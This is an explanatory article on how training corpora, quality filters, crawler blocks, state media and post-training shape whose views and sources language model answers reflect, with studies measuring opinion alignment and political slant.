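# Representation and source authority in language model outputs

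## What do representation and source authority mean in a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do the written answers that Google and Bing show with their search results. People ask them about medicines, wars, school districts and the past, and usually get back a few paragraphs. That is too short to cover everything people think or have written on a subject, so an answer includes some views, leaves out others, and relies on some sources more than others. Researchers use the word representation for which people and views an answer includes, and how it includes them. Source authority is the weight a source has in determining what a system states and cites.

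Use of these systems for information has grown fast. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported on an international survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the same survey, 57% had come across an AI-written answer in a search engine, which can happen without choosing to use AI. Using AI for news is less common. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of U.S. adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never did. That Pew Research Center survey asked about chatbots, so someone who reads AI summaries above search results could truthfully answer "never".

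A voter in a town of 20,000 people might ask a chatbot what to know before the local election. The ballot has three candidates for mayor and one measure, a small property tax to pay for more buses. Few people use chatbots this way so far. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, put the share at 8% of US adults in October, most of whom wanted to know about candidates or issues. The example is still useful because so little text exists about a small town's election that a single missing page can change the answer.

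### From corpus to answer

Work on a model begins with the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which it first learns to predict words. The developer, the company that builds the model, gathers web pages, books and other documents and runs them through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers used to select the pages to keep. This step can already tilt our voter's answer. The sitting mayor has eight years of press coverage, while one challenger, a bus driver, has a page on a social network that the developer's software never reached. Residents who speak at council meetings but write nothing online leave no trace in the corpus unless somebody else wrote down what they said. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count the people who wrote this web text among the workers who make a model possible, and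 point out that many contribute without knowing it.

The model then learns to predict the text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes this stage as the one that gives a model its knowledge of language and its store of facts. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the model so as to make this sum as large as possible:

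log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains a hundred passages that begin "A new property tax would", and seventy continue with harm to homeowners while thirty continue with better services. The sum is largest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula doesn't account for who wrote the passages, whether they are true, or whether forty of the seventy copy one press release. The developer has to deal with these issues before training, when preparing the corpus, or afterwards. A system that always writes the most likely continuation would mention harm to homeowners in every answer, although only 70 of the 100 passages do.

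A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it to do so on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, and then on feedback from people or other AI systems about which of several answers is better. Many developers also write rules for the answers. Ziems and colleagues note that the people who rank answers bring their own social position to the task, and that somebody with power over them, such as a project manager or the client who ordered the data, often decides which values they should favour. For the voter, this stage mostly affects the answer's shape and tone. If the rankers liked balanced answers, the model will give one sentence for the bus tax and one against, however opinion in the town is split. If they liked short answers, the model may leave out the paragraph on the third candidate.

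When the voter types the question, the model receives other text along with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code that wraps around a model, assembles its input and calls outside tools. Part of that input is the system prompt, instructions that the user normally does not see. Either the developer or the platform writes it. The platform is the company that offers the answers to the public, and it is often the developer itself. A system prompt might tell the model to send voters to the official election office, or never to compare candidates. Adding one sentence to it can change the answer every voter in the country gets that same afternoon, without retraining the model.

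The harness may also search the web and place some of the pages it finds in the model's input. For this election, it might find the county's sample ballot, the mayor's campaign site and a news story from two years ago. A search for the mayor's race and a search for the bus tax would return different pages, and the voter may not know which search the system ran.

A recalled answer comes only from what the model learned in training, while a retrieved answer is based on pages that the system searched for and read when the voter asked. A recalled answer cannot mention a candidate who entered the race after the developer collected the corpus. Any source it names is predicted text like the rest of the answer and may not match a real page. A retrieved answer can be up to date and can link to something the voter can open, but it can also depend heavily on the three or four pages the search returned.

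Answers often mix information from web pages with information from training. The polling hours may come from the county's page and the description of the mayor from training, but the model states both in the same even tone. Training also affects which search terms the system uses and which lines of a page it draws on, so reading the web does not remove the model's earlier leanings.

### Four meanings of representation

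People who complain that an AI answer does not represent them may have quite different faults in mind. It helps to separate four.

One kind of representation concerns opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents a method for comparing models' answers with the views of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Representativeness is the technical term for how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of a named human group. It therefore can't be judged from a single answer, and it is always relative to a particular group.

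Another sense of representation is presence, meaning who appears in the answer at all. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, uses "erasure" for when a model, given a prompt that doesn't specify a group, writes about majority groups so often that others become statistically invisible. Description is a separate issue, because a group can appear often but always in the same few roles, which Dhingra treats separately as stereotyping. Description also covers individuals, as when an answer gives two candidates' policies but the third candidate's family circumstances.

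The last meaning concerns whose reporting, research or testimony the answer cites as its sources. For example, an answer can be entirely about bus passengers without citing anyone who rides a bus.

A model's answers may do well on one of presence, description, opinion and sourcing and badly on the rest. Suppose a poll finds that 60% of a town supports the bus tax and 40% opposes it. Someone asks a chatbot a hundred times whether the tax is worth paying, and sixty answers lean towards yes and forty towards no. The answers match the town's opinions perfectly, but every one mentions only two of the three candidates, describes the passengers as too poor to own a car (half of them own one) and takes its facts from the mayor's campaign site. Now suppose the developer fixes these problems, so that the answers cover the three candidates at equal length, describe the passengers accurately and cite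 the bus company, a taxpayers' group and a regular passenger. If all hundred answers now conclude that the tax is worth paying, presence, description and sourcing have improved, but the answers no longer reflect the opinion of the 40% who oppose the tax.

The example also shows a problem with matching opinions across many answers. Each voter reads only one answer, so if a hundred conversations split 60–40, every voter still sees only one side. Dhingra distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within one answer that lays out several positions, and reports that current models tend towards the second. Such an answer may serve the voter better, but it is harder to compare with a poll because it may not lean either way.

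More variety is not always better. Dhingra mainly argues that the same variation is an error when the aim is factual accuracy and a merit when the aim is a fair picture of a population. If a tenth of the town has the wrong date for the election, nobody wants a chatbot to give the wrong date a tenth of the time. The four meanings therefore apply most strongly where a question has more than one defensible answer. Deciding which questions those are can be as contentious as answering them. For example, whether the tax would cost the typical household more than forty dollars a year looks like arithmetic, but the two campaigns may well disagree about which household is typical.

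### Source authority, and what the reader can see

Libraries and search engines also favour some sources. A librarian chooses which books to buy, and the catalogue can list only those. But a reader who looks up a subject sees the titles side by side, with authors and dates, and the catalogue doesn't indicate which book is right. A search engine also ranks its results, and more people look at the pages near the top. But the fifth result is still on the screen under its own name, and if its headline contradicts the first result, the reader may become curious.

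A written answer merges its sources into one text. If the county's page gives the poll closing time as eight o'clock and a campaign's page gives it as seven, a list of links shows both, but a chatbot will probably give only one. Citations show the reader which pages the answer used, but not those the system read and dropped or never found.

Any system that writes one answer from several pages has to weigh them somehow, so relying on source authority is not a fault in itself. Official sites deserve a lot of trust on where and when to vote, and a voter is better off if the answer follows the county's page on closing times. But a weighting that suits one question may not suit another. If the question is how well the mayor has run the buses, the town's official site is close to being the mayor's own account.

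The weighing is harder to find in a recalled answer, because the system never compares named sources side by side. A source gains authority by appearing often in the corpus, passing the filters, and resembling the answers that people preferred in post-training. Some users also ask for the weighing directly. In a survey of 45 markets, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is.

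### The early argument about web text

These concerns predate today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a large corpus is not necessarily diverse, because some perspectives are lost at each stage between writing and the finished corpus. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write more of what is online. Harassment drives some groups off the big sites; the paper cites research on Twitter in which users who received death threats lost their accounts while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who set up their own spaces elsewhere, such as older adults who blog about age discrimination, attract fewer links, so the software that collects pages is less likely to find them. Filters then remove more. The paper concludes that every stage favours the dominant viewpoint, and that models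 trained on the resulting corpus will repeat that viewpoint and may amplify it.

Bender and colleagues also described a problem they called "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk about events, but a model trained on older text keeps using the older terms. To address this, they proposed that developers choose training data deliberately and collect no more text than they can document.

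The developer of GPT-2, an early model, built its training corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, but these figures describe the people who picked the links, and other people wrote most of the pages. The evidence on Wikipedia is more direct because it describes the writers themselves, with surveys finding that between 8.8% and 15% of contributors were women or girls. The paper's strongest claim is that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up a larger share of English training text than of the general population's opinions. Bender and colleagues inferred this from who writes and what survives collection, and did not count the views in a corpus and compare the result with a survey.

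The argument is also mainly about the corpus. In 2021 a typical language model continued a piece of text, and the public had no chatbot that searched the web and cited pages. Post-training, system prompts and retrieval now also shape the answer, and each can offset a skew in the corpus or add another.

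## Whose writing do models learn from?

Since Bender and colleagues made their argument about web text, several teams have measured what corpora contain and what filters remove. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that filtered Common Crawl pages supplied 60% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Pages linked from Reddit supplied 22%, books 16% and English Wikipedia 3%. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Much of the discarded text may have been duplicates, but the rules for dropping pages matter a great deal when so much is removed.

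Most of the text available for training language models is in English. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 60% of the text on the internet is in English, a language that 17% of people speak. Open corpora have a similar imbalance. FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens of English. Its sister corpus FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000 languages and has 35 billion words of Romanian, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). Even at three tokens per Romanian word, FineWeb has over a hundred times as much English as FineWeb2 has Romanian. The English share of a model's training text can still vary, because developers choose how much of each corpus to include.

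The English text also comes mostly from a few countries. Dodge and colleagues sampled 175,000 pages from C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot, and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may use an American server, so the real gap is probably smaller.

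### How a quality filter works

Raw web pages include privacy notices, repeated menus, spam and pornography, and nobody can sort billions of them by hand. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 sorted pages by comparing them with reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from its published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022).

They began by choosing reference texts to stand for good writing: Wikipedia, a large set of books, and a copy of the Reddit-linked pages, with 80 million words from each. For contrast they took 240 million words of unsorted Common Crawl. They then trained a classifier to tell the two piles apart. For each page it computes

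P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x measures how often a particular word or short phrase occurs on the page, each w is the weight for that phrase, and b is a constant. Phrases typical of the reference texts push the score towards 1, and phrases typical of the general web push it towards 0. "Quality" here means similarity to the reference texts. The web pages used for contrast include good writing as well as bad, so the classifier is never trained on a set of specifically bad examples.

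The final step is to drop low-scoring pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists two ways of doing this. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page had a small chance of staying. RedPajama, an open corpus, used a similar classifier and dropped pages that scored below 0.25.

To see whose writing such a filter keeps, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which gave them one kind of text from many different places. They matched the schools to census data and found that schools scored higher if they were larger, in more urban counties, or in areas with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect is small, but the effects add up. Doubling the local home value adds one percentage point to a school's average score. By the study's coefficients, a school in a fully urban county, where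 60% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, scores about 11 points higher than one of the same size in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style also matter a lot. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. A student's column about getting to school without a bus would probably score below a classmate's column on the presidential race. The researchers scored about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference between outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable.

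### What blocklists and older filters removed

C4's builders also dropped any page that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. According to Dodge and colleagues' totals, this filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages but a fifth of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, perhaps because a long page has more chances to include a listed word.

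The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of these removals therefore matched the list's purpose, but the corpus also lost pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

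C4's blocklist removed 42% of the pages that software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets and may treat slang or swearing as a sign of dialect, which would inflate the gap. The blocklist is only a small part of why these dialects are rare in C4. African American English accounts for 0.07% of its pages, and without the blocklist the share would have been only about 0.1%. Most of the loss happened earlier, through pages that the crawl didn't reach or that other rules had already removed.

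Models also tend to write in standard English. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English. ChatGPT's replies had 22% fewer features of the writer's variety when that variety was standard American English, and over 84% fewer for eight others, including Nigerian and Scottish English. Post-training also teaches a formal tone, so the corpus is probably only part of the cause.

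Lucy and colleagues tested filters on a broader range of text than school newspapers. They took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, worked out what the owners did and where they lived, and ran ten filters on a page from each site. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages and treats an occupation neutrally, it should remove 10% of that occupation's pages. The GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, that filter kept 38% of news correspondents' pages, and a filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites kept 30% of mayors' pages.

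Contrary to expectation, the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth did not predict its scores. Location mattered mainly through the software that checks whether a page is in English. One such program was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The researchers found that local names and translated paragraphs can make an English page look foreign. They tested each filter alone, but developers use several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

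### Filters in current open corpora

Newer corpora use language models to judge the quality of text. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Llama-3-70B rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. A much smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings and then scored all of FineWeb. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's English sources. The model's developers also score toxicity with classifiers in nine languages, whereas C4's builders used a word list.

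Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether these filters measure content or style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged, then scored both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and across three current filters, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. The filters still favor the style of reference texts, even though the procedure no longer uses those texts. The rewriting may have altered some content by accident, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The FineWeb-Edu filter also scored some subjects, such as science, well above others.

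Developers use these filters because they improve scores on standard tests. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, for example, do better on exam-style tests than models trained on unfiltered text. But those tests measure textbook knowledge and don't show whose writing the corpus includes.

The same idea of quality has spread to other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a corpus whose builders translated FineWeb's English rating instructions into Portuguese. Strict filters cause more problems for languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers had to repeat the surviving Arabic text to fill a training run, ten times when they kept the top 10% of pages and five times when they kept the top 20%. Ziems and colleagues add that text in minority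 dialects and smaller languages can be lost before it is scored for quality, because software often fails to identify the language or dialect.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Publishers can also withdraw their own text. A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers (automated programs) may collect its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but large developers' crawlers generally comply. The sites that restrict AI crawlers are often those that supply the most text. In a 2024 audit summarised in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources in three training corpora had restrictions, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of sources.

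Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. The figure for misinformation sites was 9.1%, and popularity alone does not explain the gap.

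These figures show what sites ask for, and no one has yet measured how much the blocks have changed a commercial model's training text. A block does not remove what a developer collected earlier, and copies of an article may survive on other sites. The blocks are therefore likely to affect coverage of recent events first, because older crawls don't include them. A block can also exclude more than the publisher wants. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt cannot distinguish collecting a page for training from fetching it for a live answer, and that publishers who block AI companies often shut out archives and researchers too.

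Licensing deals can restore some of the blocked text, but only for the developer that pays. A national newspaper with lawyers and a large archive is better placed to negotiate than a two-person local paper, so deals probably favour outlets that are already prominent. Commercial developers do not publish the full contents of their corpora, so outsiders can't tell how far licensed text makes up for the blocks.

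### State media in the corpus

Governments that want to spread their views have little reason to charge for text or block crawlers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models, with China as their main case. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

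The similarity measure breaks each document into runs of five words and compares them. If two articles have 500 different runs each and share 100, their similarity is 100/500, or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. About 3.1 million Chinese pages matched, or 1.64% of the total, 12 times as many as matched a similarly sized set of Chinese Wikipedia articles. For some keywords naming political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% of the pages that mentioned them matched. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

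The training data of commercial models is secret, so the researchers tested those models indirectly. They gave GPT and Claude models the first half of each of 1,000 phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the wording was in the training data, though it doesn't show that the wording changed any of the models' answers.

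Waight and colleagues experimented on Llama 2, an open model with very little Chinese in its corpus. They continued its pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages, and then gave every version the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The experiment probably overstates the effect in a commercial model, because the text a model trains on last tends to influence it more.

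The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with it. If commercial models had been trained on the same material, their answers should also differ by language. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide the language of the prompt, and asked assistants which answer was more favorable to its subject. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. Using a model as the judge, the researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models, including on questions that real users had asked. The team has since repeated the comparison on models current in 2026, and the language gap remains.

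The gap could also arise because people who write in Chinese view China more favourably, independently of state influence. The comparison of scripted with ordinary text in the Llama experiment is evidence against this being the whole explanation. So is a study of 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways. Together, the studies make it likely that state media affect the answers, but they don't show how much of the language gap state media cause.

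### Can post-training offset the corpus?

The corpus may matter less than it used to, because post-training now shapes how a model answers. A developer can train a model to give the same answer in every language, and Waight and colleagues accept that this could remove the gap they measured. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, with GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Differences between developers can evidently be larger than differences between languages, although DeepSeek's corpus, as well as its post-training, may differ from OpenAI's.

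But the GPT and Claude models still showed the language gap after their developers' post-training. In the Llama experiment, the differences also remained after identical post-training, though the researchers used general English instructions and did not try to correct views about China. Developers can correct a slant that they know about and test for, but they are less likely to notice one that appears only in a language such as Tajik.

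Post-training also supplies little of the missing knowledge. If the filters dropped every page about the bus driver who is running for mayor, the model will still lack accurate information about that candidate unless it searches the web.

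## Whose opinions do model answers match?

Researchers also test models after post-training to see whose opinions the answers reflect. Most of them ask the model questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people, then compare the two sets of answers.

### Scoring a model against a poll

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues described a widely used version of this method in 2023, in the study behind the Stanford HAI brief. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups.

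A researcher can show a model a poll question with the options lettered A to D, ask for a letter, and read off the probability the model gives each letter. The researcher then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and treats them like the percentages in a poll. If the developer keeps the probabilities private, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

Suppose a pollster asks bus passengers in our voter's town whether they support the bus tax. The table compares their answers with a model's.

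| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Passengers, running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Model, running total | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between running totals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.6, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers. It measures how much probability has to move, and how many options along, to turn the model's answers into the passengers'. The OpinionQA score for a question is

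1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. Here the score is 1 − 1.6/3, or about 0.47. The average over all the questions is the model's representativeness for that group.

A score of 1 is a perfect match, while a score of 0 would require everyone in the group to choose one end of the scale and the model to put all its probability on the other. Real scores are therefore rarely close to 0. Even a model with no leaning, which gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25, would score 0.83 against these passengers.

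Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance instead in their study of opinions around the world, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. To compute that distance, they averaged the two distributions, measured how far each one was from the average, and combined the results. This method ignores the order of the options. Suppose every passenger strongly supports the tax. A model that puts all its probability on "support" gets an OpinionQA score of 0.67, and one that puts it all on "strongly oppose" gets 0. The Jensen-Shannon measure gives both models the lowest possible score, even though the first model's answer is closer to the passengers' opinion. The measure suits questions whose options have no natural order.

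### The 2023 results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now obsolete. The models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not eliminate the mismatch.

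Durmus and colleagues compared one Anthropic model's answers with those of people in different countries. They tested the model in three ways, using GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys.

In the first experiment, the model answered the questions as written. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, and they varied less than people's answers did. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

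When the model was asked how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but they could overshoot. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that option a probability of under 1% when asked directly, and 74% when asked how a Russian would answer.

Finally, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this did not bring the answers closer to opinion in the countries where people speak those languages. Waight and colleagues found that the language of a question changes the answer, but they measured how favourable the answers were to China and its government. Answers can become more favourable without coming closer to what Chinese people tell pollsters.

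The two studies reach different conclusions about post-training. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their model with more and less training on human feedback and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on which countries' opinions it matched. Both results could be right, because OpinionQA compared models that differed in more than their feedback training, and it looked at groups within one country.

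Results can also differ when the survey comes from another country. For Fundar's *Algorithmic Biases and Social Representation in Generative Language Models (LLM)*, researchers in Argentina asked three early models 78 questions from a Latin American survey. All three models' answers were closest to those of men interested in politics. GPT-3.5's answers were more like those of people on the right, whereas American studies usually find that models lean left. But GPT-3.5 chose no option on 53 of the 78 questions, so its result is based on the other 25. When asked about "our country", the other two models answered about the United States.

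### Differences between groups

A model's average answer can be close to a population's even when the model gets the differences within that population wrong. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models. The researchers prompted each model to answer as up to 687 kinds of people, defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The questions covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those in the World Values Survey, an international poll.

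The researchers' accuracy measure uses the same formula as OpinionQA, and the model's median score was 0.83. They also scored a trivial guess that gave every kind of person the survey's overall average. This guess scored between 0.85 and 0.92, and it did at least as well as the model in 157 of 164 runs.

The researchers next tested whether the models showed disagreement between the right groups. Suppose renters and students in the voter's town have similar views on the bus tax, while homeowners disagree with both. If a model's students answer like homeowners and only its renters differ, the model has the right amount of disagreement but between the wrong groups. The researchers ranked all pairs of groups by how far apart their answers were, once in the survey and once in the model's output, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the model had every pair in the right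 order. The median was 0.06, close to no relationship.

Earlier studies had found that models understate the differences between groups, and most of these models did too. But more variation was not enough to fix the problem. In nine runs, unmodified models exaggerated the differences, and only one of those runs had a correlation above 0.1.

People who support one policy often oppose another, and a model could get the support for each policy right but miss this link. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such links, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. For ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, they calculated how strongly the average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups. They did the same for a model told to answer as each group, and for versions of it that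 other researchers had trained on posts from online forums for these groups. The trained versions came closer to people's answers on individual questions. The instructed model did slightly better on the links between questions, but neither method reproduced the human pattern.

Each of those correlations is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten groups, and the model, phi-3, is small and old. Both studies also told the model whom to answer as, so their results apply more to simulating polls with models than to the answers an ordinary user reads. They still show that a good average score is weak evidence that a model represents a population.

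Post-training may partly explain why answers vary so little. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than models that have only been pretrained. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that models without post-training are better for simulations in which the model writes as a member of a group. However, hardly anyone uses such models as chatbots.

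### Political slant

The best-known measurements concern the political left and right. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It places the respondent on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews the wider research on slant and reports that most leading models lean left of centre. The evidence on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is mixed. Some evaluations found that it also leans left, while another found that it was the only one of eight models to lean right.

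A single left-right score can hide differences between topics. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models that anyone can download. Ceron and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that most models favour particular policies, but found too little evidence of a consistent ideology across topics.

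Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Readers judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's the next most, while the average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

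One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated that answer as left-leaning. They rated a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of the study, which covered the major models available by late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

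The agreement between the parties makes it unlikely that only Republicans perceive the slant. But the ratings measure what readers perceive. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong. The questions were mainly about values, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, and some developers do this in their own bias tests. But Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Sakhawat and colleagues asked models to classify news articles by political leaning and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of the far-left content but only 2% of the far-right.

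### The case against survey questions

People rarely give a chatbot a multiple-choice questionnaire, and they may get a different answer when they ask in their own words. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts that pushed the model to choose one of the four options, none of which is neutral.

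When the researchers left out the instruction to choose one of the options, many models rarely chose one. Three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a hand-checked sample of the invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. The questionnaire has no option for such answers, though a reader might consider them balanced.

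Small differences in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, its position on the political compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still to take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test and mostly disagreed in free text. They never switched the other way. This suggests that the multiple-choice format made the models more likely to agree with any statement, although the free-text prompts could instead have pushed them towards disagreement.

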